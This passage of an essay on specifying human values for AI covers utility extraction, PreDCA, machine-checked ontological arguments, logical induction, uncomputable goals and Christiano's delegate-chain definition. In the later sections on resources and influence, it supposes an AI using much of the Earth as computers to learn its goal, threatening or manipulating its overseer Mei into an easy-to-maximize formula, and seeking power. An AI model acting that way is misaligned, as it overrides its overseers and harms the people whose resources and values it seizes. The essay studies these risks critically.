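Kosoy expected most such choices to be harmless. In an online discussion with Christiano about inferring values from behaviour, she accepted that a definition of someone's utility function might not be perfectly exact. She pointed out that the same is true of the universal prior, which depends on a model of computation, but that all "non-contrived" models lead to similar priors. She expected all non-contrived ways of extracting a utility function to agree similarly well, closely enough that a superintelligent AI could maximize any of the resulting functions and still create an excellent future.

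If she is right, the sceptics' list is accurate but unimportant. The figures for Ana deliberately put the two readings close together. In a real brain, one reading might have an advantage of thousands of bits at every plausible weight and in every ordinary programming language.

The comparison with the universal prior is weaker than it looks, however, because data gradually correct a prior. If one language needs 100 more bits than another to state a law of nature, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by only about 35, and the predictions still converge on the truth. This protection applies only to prediction, since Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of language can do AIXI lasting harm. Nothing similar corrects a mistake about Ana's values. An AI that has adopted reading A will keep buying her cigarettes, and because both readings predict the same behaviour, nothing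 she does will count as evidence for reading B. A general proof also shows that behaviour alone does not determine a person's values.

Christiano tested Kosoy's approach by asking whether an AI that looked for the utility function that best explains a committee's decisions would find a fair compromise between the members. Kosoy showed that it would find a weighted average of their utility functions if the committee was already efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. Christiano replied that hardly any real committee is efficient. He could not see how to recover the compromise from flawed decisions, except by predicting how the members would reflect and then running that process.

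Kosoy answered with the example of a patient who takes a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think, but a conventional one after working out what a clinical trial implies. We can explain both choices by assuming that the patient wants whichever pill works and makes mistakes when rushed. The extracted utility function then ranks the conventional pill higher, although the patient may usually take the homeopathic one. But we could also assume that the patient likes homeopathic pills and makes mistakes after long deliberation. Kosoy acknowledged that searching for values and errors together might overfit, and that she had no impeccable argument against this. She thought the right theory would strike a balance, because attributing human values to humans seems natural even to an outside observer.

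*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers a similar hope for Christiano's simulated person, that almost anyone who reflects for long enough will find the right utility function from any starting point. The essay says this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, since an AI that optimizes for a close approximation may produce something very different from what the true function favours. For example, two utility functions could agree about every choice Ana has ever faced but disagree about a world in which machines keep her permanently content. Only a powerful AI could bring about that world, so her past behaviour would give little help in choosing between the two functions.

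Evidence for Kosoy's expectation would therefore have to concern the outcomes a powerful AI would choose. Several groups could independently write extraction procedures, apply them to the same simple simulated agents, and check how the best outcome under each resulting utility function scores on the others. Each group could also vary its weights, programming language and division of outcomes, and record where the result changes, as Ana's does at a weight of 1.71. If the results stayed the same over a wide range, even as the agents became more complex, it would be more plausible that they would stay the same for people. A proof that limits how far reasonable procedures can disagree would be better still.

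There appears to be no such comparison of the four specifications. Anyone who attempts one should decide in advance which choices count as contrived. Otherwise, each group could explain a disagreement by calling the other groups' choices contrived, and Kosoy's claim would be true by definition.

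## How a written specification can be shown to be wrong

Turing proved by reasoning alone that the program H could not exist. Readers can also look for mistakes in a specification of values without running it, and part of the dispute over exact specifications is about how many they would find.

The driving score above is the minutes saved minus ten times the passengers' discomfort. A compiler would catch an undefined term or a mismatched type in it. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, could expose a contradiction if the programmer had also required every journey to have a positive score. It could also confirm that the car scores best with nobody in it, because an empty car has no passengers to feel discomfort. That result is consistent, but the programmer is unlikely to want it. The score also leaves out pedestrians, which is obviously wrong but breaks no rule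 of logic or of the programming language.

### Undefined terms and mismatched types

PreDCA uses a quantity g to measure how hard it would be to do as well as the user by following a random policy. One reader of Leake's formulas asked which probability distribution the random policies came from. The choice of distribution affects which goal PreDCA infers. Suppose all policies are equally likely and a million-bit program reproduces everything the user does. After two million yes-or-no choices, the goal "do exactly what this program would do" has a g of two million but a complexity of only about a million. With enough choices, it beats any simpler goal that leaves some of them unexplained, and PreDCA infers that the user only wants to keep behaving the same way. A reply pointed to a distribution that favours simple policies. The user's own policy then has a probability of at least about 2^−1,000,000,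 which keeps g from growing much beyond a million.

Ku's mistake about gambles was a type mismatch, because her social welfare function ranked outcomes but not lotteries between them. The reader who noticed this in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how the function would choose between the median outcome and a 50 per cent chance of either the best or the worst. Ana ranks not smoking first, smoking on the balcony second and smoking indoors last. If these are worth 10, 9 and 0, the balcony is better than a coin flip between the other two, which is worth 5 on average. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the coin flip is better. Ana's ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which option to choose.

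An AI is almost never certain what its actions will lead to, so it would need an answer nearly every time it acted. Ku thought she would have to make the functions range over lotteries. A compiler would not have detected the problem, because her program ends when it returns the ranking and contains no agent that uses it. If she had connected the ranking to AIXI's planning formula, which multiplies values by probabilities, the types would not have matched. The repair also affects other parts of the program, such as a rule that merges rankings by counting disagreements, which would need a new way of counting because there are infinitely many lotteries.

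A statement can also pass every type check and still be the wrong statement. By Cantor's theorem, no function from a set to its subsets can reach every subset. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, replaced the subsets with objects of any type. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL accepted the new statement as well formed, but Nitpick, a program that searches for small models in which a statement is true or false, refuted it with one object on each side of the function.

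### A contradiction in Gödel's axioms

Much of the experience with machine-checked philosophy comes from an argument for the existence of God that Kurt Gödel wrote down in 1970. He left the term "positive property" undefined, but assumed that either a property or its negation is positive, never both, and that any property necessarily implied by a positive one is also positive. He defined a being as God-like if it has every positive property.

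Gödel also defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. One of his axioms is that necessary existence is positive.

These axioms contradict one another because Gödel did not require a thing to have its own essence. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. A thing could then exist necessarily only if something were different from itself, which is impossible. Nothing can therefore have necessary existence, so necessary existence trivially implies both being red and not being red. This makes both positive, but the axioms allow only one of them to be positive.

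An automated theorem prover called Leo-II found the contradiction in 2013, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016) report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*. They spent considerable time working out what the prover had done, and had to reconstruct its refutation in Isabelle. The philosopher Robert Adams had already noticed that a property that nothing could have would be an essence of everything, and that this led to undesirable conclusions, but he did not point out the contradiction.

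Gödel had shown a short version of the argument to the logician Dana Scott, who avoided the problem by accident. Scott thought it natural to add that a thing has its own essence, which blocks the contradiction. When the mathematician Timothy Chow called the mistake a "minor, fixable bug" on a mailing list, Benzmüller (2022) replied in the thread *Odifreddi* that as far as he knew, nobody had found it before Leo-II. Both points seem fair, since the repair takes one clause but the argument had been famous for about forty years. Such a small slip could be serious in a specification of values, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including any about what an AI should do.

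Consistency is a weak test, however. Benzmüller and Scott also tried a different repair, which stopped a property that nothing could have from implying every other property. Nitpick then found two small models of the axioms they had stated so far. One contained a God-like being. In the other, the only object did not actually exist, and the property that nothing could have was positive. The axioms were consistent, but they allowed "positive" to mean something absurd. A further axiom, based on Gödel's remark that any number of positive properties can be combined, excluded the second model.

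### Consequences that somebody may not want

Scott's version passes the consistency check but implies that every truth is a necessary truth, which philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose it rained in Vienna yesterday. In Scott's version, a God-like being exists, and it has the property of being such that it rained in Vienna yesterday. Being God-like is its essence, so anything God-like in any possible world also has this property. Every possible world contains a God-like being, so it rained in Vienna in all of them. The same reasoning applies to any other truth.

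Many philosophers have taken the modal collapse as a reason to change Gödel's axioms, and Benzmüller mentions in the *Odifreddi* thread that variants by Melvin Fitting and by Anderson and Gettings avoid it. But Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel wanted the collapse. People have to decide whether a consequence that a prover derives refutes the axioms.

A proof assistant can also show which assumptions a result depends on. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translated the whole study into a second proof assistant, Lean, and compared 548 pairs of statements mechanically to check that they matched. Lean can list the postulates that each proof uses. Scott's conclusion and the modal collapse both need only one assumption about how possible worlds are related, namely that if one world is possible from another, the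 reverse also holds. A similar list for MetaEthical.AI would show a critic which of Ku's assumptions a result about Ana depends on.

The first formal logic of obligation, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, suffers from a similar collapse. Combined with classical logic, his principles imply that whatever is the case ought to be the case. To look for a repair, one can first decide which formulas a logic of obligation should imply. It should not imply that whatever is the case is obligatory, that whatever is obligatory is the case, or that a duty to do one of two things is always a duty to do a particular one of them. It should imply that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. When theorem provers and model finders tested Mally's principles with seven different logics, only one gave the right result for all four formulas. The programs did the proofs, but people chose the formulas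 and decided which results were right.

### Repairing a moral argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent who acts for purposes must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. He reasoned that if I act for a purpose, I regard it as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every other agent.

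In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) formalized the argument in Isabelle/HOL without trying to defend it. They found that the conclusion did not follow until they repaired three premises.

| Subject | What they added or changed |
|---|---|
| Goodness | If an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, the agent ought to bring it about |
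| Interference | Somebody successfully interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible |
| Obligation | "Ought implies can" becomes "ought implies ought to be able to" |

With these premises, Isabelle checked the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop, and Nitpick found a model of the theory with one individual and two possible worlds. The third repair is closer to Gewirth's text than the slogan it replaces, because he wrote that someone who has an obligation ought to be free to fulfil it.

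The premise about interference is harder to accept. Suppose an earthquake makes it impossible for Ana to enjoy freedom and well-being. The premise implies that somebody is interfering with her, although no one has done anything. It is exact, consistent with the other premises and useful in the proof, yet it gives the wrong answer in a clear case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller suggest assessing a theory's axioms partly by whether they can be used to prove the wanted theorems and disprove the others. This is sensible if the wanted theorems cover many clear cases, but if the only one is the conclusion under dispute, an author can keep adding premises until it follows.

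Model finders can limit this risk by showing whether an addition already follows from the existing axioms. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) used Nitpick to check that Kant's principle of acting only on maxims one could will as universal laws did not already follow from the underlying logic of obligation. Nitpick then found a model that satisfied the logic with the principle added. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses countermodels, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, to show that certain claims in Spinoza's *Ethics* do not follow from given axioms.

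### Help from language models

Researchers increasingly use language models for autoformalization, the translation of ordinary prose into statements that a proof assistant can check. Min and colleagues (2026) point out that most of this work translates single statements, whereas a real formalization needs a web of definitions and axioms before anyone can state the theorem. This is a particular problem in moral philosophy, which has no standard library defining "good" or "interference". *Thinking Machines*, a 2025 review, warns that a proof assistant may accept a model's formalization even though the model has not captured the idea behind it. It also raises the concern that automatic translation skips the stage at which people ask whether an assumption is necessary. Formalizing Gewirth was useful largely because of that stage. A language model that added the premise about interference without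 saying so would also produce a valid proof, and readers might never learn that the argument needed the premise.

Benzmüller and Scott had left three questions open, mostly about whether parts of Gödel's argument hold under weaker assumptions. In July 2026, Benzmüller suggested in a talk that AI systems might help answer them, and proofs for some followed within a day. He explains in *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) that he did not circulate the proofs because they seemed to rely on terms that name a particular possible world. Gödel's logic has no such terms. Isabelle allows them only because Benzmüller had translated that logic into a richer one, so a proof could be correct for the translation without being a proof in the original logic.

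He therefore checked the terms substituted for variables in the proofs of all 427 results in the earlier study. An automatic test certified 313 of them. The other 114 contained terms that a prover had introduced, and for each he supplied a proof that did pass. When he returned to the open questions, he found that the axiom about combining any number of positive properties also allowed combining none. This loophole settled all three questions, but too easily to convince anyone. He then required at least two different properties and answered the questions again. In one version of the argument, the new requirement made a God-like being impossible until he also narrowed another clause. Only an exact version of the axiom showed how much depended on whether "any number" in Gödel's footnote included zero.

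### A reversed sign

Leake's exposition of PreDCA originally contained an inequality that pointed the wrong way. To infer a person's goals, the formula counted the random policies that do at most as well as the person, instead of those that do at least as well. A reader noticed that, under this formula, someone who was good at pursuing a goal would be unlikely to have it. Leake checked with Kosoy and found the cause. Kosoy had written the theory with loss functions, which are lower for better outcomes, and Leake had rewritten it with utility functions without reversing the sign.

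The earlier tea example shows how much this matters. As before, 4 of the 1,024 possible policies lead to tea, but suppose PreDCA considers only these three goals, with invented complexities.

| Utility function | K(U) | Policies at least as good | Probability | Policies at most as good | Probability with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having tea | 6 | 4 | 93.9% | 1,024 | 0.7% |
| Avoiding tea | 7 | 1,024 | 0.2% | 4 | 88.3% |
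| Indifference | 2 | 1,024 | 5.9% | 1,024 | 11.0% |

If the sign were reversed, an AI would conclude that the user had been trying to avoid tea and had failed badly. The reversed formula has no undefined terms, type errors or contradictions. Utility and loss are both functions from outcomes to numbers, and only people know whether they meant higher or lower numbers to be better. The reader found the mistake by asking what the formula implied about a competent agent, which did not require calculating any Kolmogorov complexity.

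Another reader used the same method against the corrected formula. One utility function might value happiness as certain chemical states of the brain, and another might value the happiness that people would endorse if they were much wiser. The first is plausibly simpler, and ordinary human behaviour serves both about equally well. PreDCA would then assign the first a higher probability, although an AI that maximized it might keep human brains in vats. Nobody has shown that the first function is simpler, so this is not a proof. But the reader only needed to judge which function was probably simpler, not how complex either one was, and could make the objection because Leake had written down how complexity affects the result.

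### The criterion a machine cannot check

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed four criteria for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other three allow. His example was the word "fish", which people once used for whales too. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because many more generalizations are true of the animals that remain.

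Compilers and proof assistants are good at checking exactness. They can also give a rough measure of simplicity, by counting definitions and axioms, and some evidence of fruitfulness, if many theorems follow from them. They cannot check similarity to the vague concept that people started with, because they can only compare formal texts and there is no formal text of that concept.

Gödel's ontological argument illustrates how a formal requirement can differ from what its writer wanted, a problem that engineers who verify software also face. Benzmüller and Scott rewrote his axioms in terms of negative properties and proved that an evil being necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being, because the axioms never determine what "positive" means and the new version only swaps the labels.

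Carnap accepted that a precise replacement for a concept could differ somewhat from the original if it was more fruitful, and zoologists lost little when they stopped counting whales as fish. A specification of values can depart less from the original concept. If it defines "what Ana would want on reflection" as something neater than what she would actually want, the theory may be more elegant, but an AI that uses it will pursue the wrong goal.

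People can still test similarity indirectly by writing down their judgments about clear cases. For example, a competent tea-drinker is not trying to avoid tea. A proof assistant may be able to show that a definition agrees with some of these judgments, and simulations of simple agents can test whether it agrees with others. But such judgments, like past behaviour, are a poor guide to worlds that only a very powerful AI could bring about.

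## Whether an AI could pursue a goal it cannot compute

A specification might pass every check by readers and proof assistants and still be useless to an AI that cannot work out what it returns. In Christiano's 2012 definition, the AI's utility is the number that Mei submits after perhaps millions of simulated years, and no physical computer could run that simulation. Defenders of such definitions answer that the AI does not have to run it, because people often act on estimates of results they have not calculated. A shopper with thirty items in a basket, mostly costing two or three pounds each, knows that the total is probably near £75 and almost certainly below £200, and can put something back before the cashier adds it up. The AI would likewise form beliefs about what the program returns and choose the action that scores best given those beliefs.

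Standard probability theory does not allow such beliefs. LessWrong's topic page *Logical uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi is odd. Arithmetic already fixes the answer, but someone who does not know it can reasonably give each possibility a probability of one half. In the standard theory, however, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The answer follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the answer, and of the result of every other calculation.

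*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) relaxes this requirement by representing one state of mind with several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice. As the agent's attention shifts, it gains access to further batches of obvious logical consequences. It can then maximize expected utility without knowing everything that follows from its beliefs.

### Acting on a guess about a program

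Suppose a program X defines an AI's goal, and the AI is 90 per cent sure that X returns goal 1 rather than goal 2. The AI can take action a or action b.

| Action | Score under goal 1 | Score under goal 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The expected score of a is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73, so the AI takes a. It would switch to b if its confidence in goal 1 fell below about 71 per cent.

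If the AI could learn the output of X first, it would take action a under goal 1 and action b under goal 2, for an expected score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. This is 0.05 more than it expects from acting on its guess, so if learning the output would reduce the score by more than 0.05, the AI does better to act on its guess.

Usually the AI could do only a partial calculation, which identifies the right goal most of the time. Such a calculation is useful only if it might change what the AI does.

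| How often the calculation is right | Confidence in goal 1 if it points to goal 2 | Action in that case | Value of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | a | 0 |
| 80% | 69% | b | 0.004 |
| 95% | 32% | b | 0.039 |
| 100% | 0% | b | 0.05 |

A calculation that is right three times in four has no value here, because the AI would take action *a* whatever the result. An AI may therefore have good reason to stop calculating long before it knows its goal.

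The example assumes that the two goals score actions on the same scale. Multiplying every score under goal 2 by ten leaves that goal's preferences unchanged, but a is then worth 0.82 and b is worth 1.14, so the AI takes b. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because Mei submits a single number.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post by Christiano, extends the idea to decision theory. Designers could define an action's score as how good they would judge it after idealized reflection. That reflection would also settle which probabilities and decision rules they should have used. An AI unsure what they would conclude could still act sensibly on its best guess. Christiano adds that the designers' idealized judgment only has to be as wise as the AI's, because good consequences that the AI cannot anticipate will not affect its choice.

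### Logical induction

The figure of 90 per cent could come from an algorithm like the one in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The algorithm gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process lists proven theorems. The paper presents this as a market, in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are programs that work out their trades in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

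Suppose a share in "X returns goal 1" costs 70 cents and a share in "X returns goal 2" costs 50 cents, although X cannot return both. A trader who sells one of each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least 20 cents without knowing anything about X. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this every day. The criterion therefore requires any excess of the combined price over $1 to shrink toward zero. Each day the algorithm combines a growing set of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

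Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. By day n, the market comes to assign a probability close to 1 to "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n", however long that run would take. If the digits of pi are too hard to predict, it comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit is a 7". Its current estimate of a quantity also comes to match its current prediction of its later estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after verifying enough of them.

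The market can also price sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". The price of that sentence gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. An AI with Christiano's goal would need a similar ability, because Mei may examine the AI's actions, which depend on what it expects her to do.

The algorithm takes a great deal of computation because it finds patterns by brute force, and nobody can tell it to concentrate on one question. No program can calculate how long a provable sentence will take to reach a price near $1, because such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues intend the algorithm as a theoretical standard, like Solomonoff's universal prior, rather than for practical use.

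The strongest guarantees concern infinite sequences of sentences, and this limitation matters even more for a specification of values. The price of any particular sentence may stay badly wrong for an arbitrarily long time, and Mei's number is one output of one program. An AI could place it in a sequence by asking what Mei would submit after an hour, a day, a year and so on, and check the first few cases by simulation. If the sequence has a pattern that a fast trader can find, the market's prices will eventually reflect it. The theorem does not guarantee that this will happen before the million-year case, which is the one the AI needs.

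### When no finite computation gives the answer

So far, running X for long enough would show which goal it gives. Suppose instead that X is defined to give goal 2 if a certain program P ever stops and goal 1 if P runs forever. Running P could show that X gives goal 2, but only a proof that P never stops could establish that X gives goal 1.

P may also run forever without the AI's axioms being able to prove it. The price of "P stops" then settles strictly between $0 and $1, and different markets that satisfy the criterion may settle at different prices. An AI that settled on 10 per cent would take action a, which is the right action because the goal is goal 1. An AI that settled on 40 per cent would take b, and further thinking might never correct it. Neither AI would ever obtain the certainty that was worth up to 0.05.

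Something similar could happen with MetaEthical.AI, which uses Kolmogorov complexity to compare rival accounts of a brain. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that no consistent set of axioms can prove that a particular object's complexity exceeds a certain limit, which depends on the axioms. An AI could keep finding shorter versions of two accounts of Ana's brain, but above that limit it could never prove that it had found the shortest. It would have to judge which account is simpler from the results of its searches so far.

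A time limit on the programs Mei runs would make the problem easier. Every run would have a definite result, so the definition would be intractable instead of uncomputable, and the guarantees would be stronger. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that, for a sequence of programs that never stop, the market learns not to expect them to stop within any computable time limit. However, the limit on Mei's programs may change the answer if she needed a program that runs longer.

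### Preferences that no program computes

The alignment researcher Abram Demski denies that a rational agent's utility function has to be computable. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he imagines an agent that gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as an endless string of zeros, with a 1 on the day it presses the button. A program that stops has read only finitely many digits, so it cannot distinguish a history with no 1 from one whose 1 comes later. So no program can compute this utility for every history.

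The agent may still be able to compute its expected utility. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(2^n + 1). Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −9.98 after ten. The agent can update these figures with arithmetic alone, and they give it a strong reason to press the button at once.

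Demski therefore treats expectations about events as basic, in a framework that goes back to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "I press the button this week", and the agent never has to assign a value to a complete world. Its expectations only have to be consistent, meaning that the value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can then have preferences about people, tables and diamonds without defining them in terms of particles.

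One reviewer was not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable preferences, and also changed the probabilities in the example. The original expected utility was easy to calculate only because of the probabilities the agent started with. Suppose instead that the agent starts a randomly chosen program and presses the button when that program stops. Its expected utility then depends on the probability that a random program stops, which no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary accuracy.

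In the version Demski prefers, the agent updates its expectations by logical induction. He admits that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still giving a high probability to pressing it eventually. Its beliefs would be consistent, yet its designers might strongly object to its behaviour. Demski's argument removes one reason for thinking that an AI could not have an uncomputable goal, but a serious limitation remains, because an AI with perfectly consistent expectations may still be permanently wrong about what the goal favours.

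### Resources and influence

An AI may decide that an estimate is not good enough. In the example above, learning the output of X raises the expected score from 0.73 to 0.78. If scores are proportional to the resources the AI has left, it gains by using up to 6.4 per cent of everything within its reach to run X, which could easily include the Earth. One reader of Christiano's proposal feared that an AI would consume the universe in this way.

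The usual reply is that the goal does not require the AI to run the program. A better reply is that the harm done by running it also counts against the AI's score. If turning the Earth into computers scores zero under both goals, the AI will not do it to find out which goal it has. But the AI has to know this before it knows which goal it has. Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as we are could reason about Mei as well as we can, perhaps by watching people or asking them. An AI that was good at engineering but poor at predicting people would have the most to learn from a large calculation, and it would also be the least able to predict what the calculation would destroy.

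The AI might also try to influence Mei, since she can simulate it and it can choose its behaviour with her reaction in mind. For example, she might discover that the AI will do something terrible unless she submits a formula that is easy to maximize. The AI gains from being disposed to make this threat if she would give in, but the threat is pointless if she finishes the formula without considering the AI.

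Defenders therefore distinguish between two ways the AI could raise the number. It is supposed to do so by acting well under a finished definition, not by affecting how Mei writes the definition. One defender added that Mei could notice any trap that readers can see today, and would have far longer to think about it. This helps only if she notices the trap before she walks into it. It also doesn't protect the AI itself, which might lose a bargain with another agent and effectively abandon its goal, or suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone hostile.

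### Power without understanding

The AI might also become powerful without being able to predict anything useful about Mei's number. If it expects the same number whatever it does, the goal gives it no reason to choose one action over another. It could also learn a false pattern. For example, Mei might submit higher numbers after a day's thought if she has just read a cheerful report, and the AI might wrongly expect the same after a million years of thought.

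Mathematicians can often reason about an expression without evaluating it. The number 7^(10^100) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but we can tell that its last digit is 1, because the last digits of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1 and 10^100 is divisible by four. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which nobody could check one by one.

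Results like these count against the view that an AI can know only the outputs of programs it has run. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could predict what simulated people would conclude. The powers of 7 follow a short cycle, and a proof assistant can check each step of a proof, but there may be no shortcut to predicting where Mei's reflection ends, and nobody could check the prediction. The AI may need to know only something crude, such as that she would not approve of a world in which everyone is dead. Its ability to prove theorems does not show whether it could predict even that, or whether it would know which of its predictions to trust.

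### Christiano's later definition

Christiano later gave two reasons for seeking an alternative to his 2012 definition. An AI that could acquire power might be unable to reason about something so abstract, and the simulated people would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. He now wanted to define utility through questions that any sufficiently capable AI should be able to answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, contains the new definition. The report is mainly about how to get an AI to answer truthfully about what it knows, and ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

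The definition uses a chain of delegates. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock Mei's door tonight. It predicts what would happen to Mei in each case. She asks it questions and learns that one possible Mei of tomorrow has eaten and slept well, while the other has missed a meal. She chooses which of them to trust with the next decision. That Mei chooses among the people who might exist a day later, and so on. The AI has to predict these later choices, because the people who would make them do not exist yet. At the end of a very long chain, the last delegate judges what the AI should do tonight. Today's Mei never has to evaluate the distant future, because she leaves that to people who have had time to understand it.

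The AI could assume, without predicting the last delegate's opinions in detail, that she will want people to have stayed safe and will want resources and influence that she can use. An AI seeking power for itself has to reason similarly about resources that its later copies will use. An AI clever enough to compete for power over the long term should therefore be clever enough to follow most of the definition.

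Small mistakes could accumulate along the chain. If each daily choice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going irreversibly wrong, about 97 per cent of ten-year chains would contain such a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this sort of risk as essentially inevitable, because people already become who they are through a series of everyday choices.

The definition has two safeguards against manipulation. The person who evaluates a future does not live in it, so the AI gains nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please. The AI also compares many possible futures. Suppose someone shows Mei an advertisement so cleverly chosen that five years later she devotes her life to making paperclips and sees nothing wrong with how she got there. Beforehand, she would have been just as happy to see any of a thousand other advertisements, and she would have thought the paperclip plan was bad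 after seeing almost any of them. The AI can see from the comparison that her choice is unusual, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

This second safeguard can backfire when good conditions are rare. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the typical judgment across possible futures would be a mad one. The AI would then have to give more weight to conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about what would have happened if other agents had acted differently, which may be another unsolved problem.

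The report does not claim that the definition is fully precise. It gives no formula for choosing a favourite delegate or combining the views of several possible ones, so the definition lacks the exactness that distinguished the 2012 version. Its purpose is also more modest. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, the aim is for AI to give people time and safety to work out what they want, not to decide for them what they value.

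Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory, doubted that the new questions were as easy as Christiano hoped. He argued that an AI can gain power by predicting only likely futures, but the chain might pass through futures the AI considers very unlikely. He also asked how anyone would get the last delegate's opinion about tonight's decision when she is thinking about her own life. One could copy her into a virtual room and explain the situation, but she would then know she was not in the real world, as Mei would in the original proposal.

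Christiano replied that he wanted the delegates to be as similar as possible to people who will actually exist, and to say only what they want for their own futures. The AI would consider a different course of action only if it could not give them that. He conceded that the strongest form of this probably would not work. A delegate who had grown wiser might realize that something in her past had been a mistake, but keep quiet because undoing it would mean she never existed.

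## Whether uncomputable ideals can guide bounded agents

An AI that cannot compute its goal has to act on estimates, and any practical version of an uncomputable definition falls short of the original. Defenders reply that most ideals cannot be fully reached either. A carpenter cannot cut a perfectly straight edge, but the ideal still guides her because she can use a ruler to tell which of two boards is straighter, and she can expect the straighter one to make the tighter joint.

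Ray Solomonoff made a similar claim for his universal prior, which he thought could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) compares this with ideal epistemology, the search for norms of rationality that no actual reasoner could satisfy but that people could approximate. The philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended this project. Prediction is a good test of the claim because mathematicians know a lot about which of the universal prior's properties are lost in anything a computer can run.

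### No program can learn every pattern

In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. He thought that a good inductive method should eventually detect every pattern a program could produce, and that it should itself be computable. He then proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any proposed method, the proof builds a sequence that the method predicts badly. Laplace's rule, for example, adds one to the number of ones so far and divides by the number of bits so far plus two to estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1. The next bit in the sequence is a 1 whenever the rule gives a 1 a probability of at most one half, and a 0 otherwise.

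| Bits so far | Probability the rule gives to a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The bits alternate in an obvious pattern, but Laplace's rule never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half. Adding the hypothesis that the bits alternate would improve the rule, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved version. If a program can calculate a method's forecasts, another program can use them to generate a sequence on which the method fails.

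This argument does not apply to an uncomputable method. An average of the forecasts of all computable predictors, with some weight on each, would learn every computable pattern. But no program can list exactly these predictors, because it would have to determine which programs always return an answer. The universal prior avoids this problem by including programs that may stop printing, so estimates of a string's prior probability can only rise towards the true value.

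However, a forecast is one such probability divided by another, and the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.01 for "x followed by 1" and 0.02 for x, so the forecast of a 1 is 50 per cent. If the search finds a program that prints x and then 0, the estimate for x might rise to 0.03, and the forecast would fall to 33 per cent. If it next finds a program that prints x and then 1, both estimates might rise by 0.02, and the forecast would rise to 60 per cent. The forecast is limit-computable, which means that successive estimates of it converge on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

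A halting oracle would not make it possible to meet both of Putnam's conditions. A predictor that used the oracle could not learn every pattern that programs with the same oracle can produce, because one of those programs could produce a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Sterkenburg concludes that no method of prediction can be universal, and that the universal prior does not come close to being so.

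### Neth's dilemma

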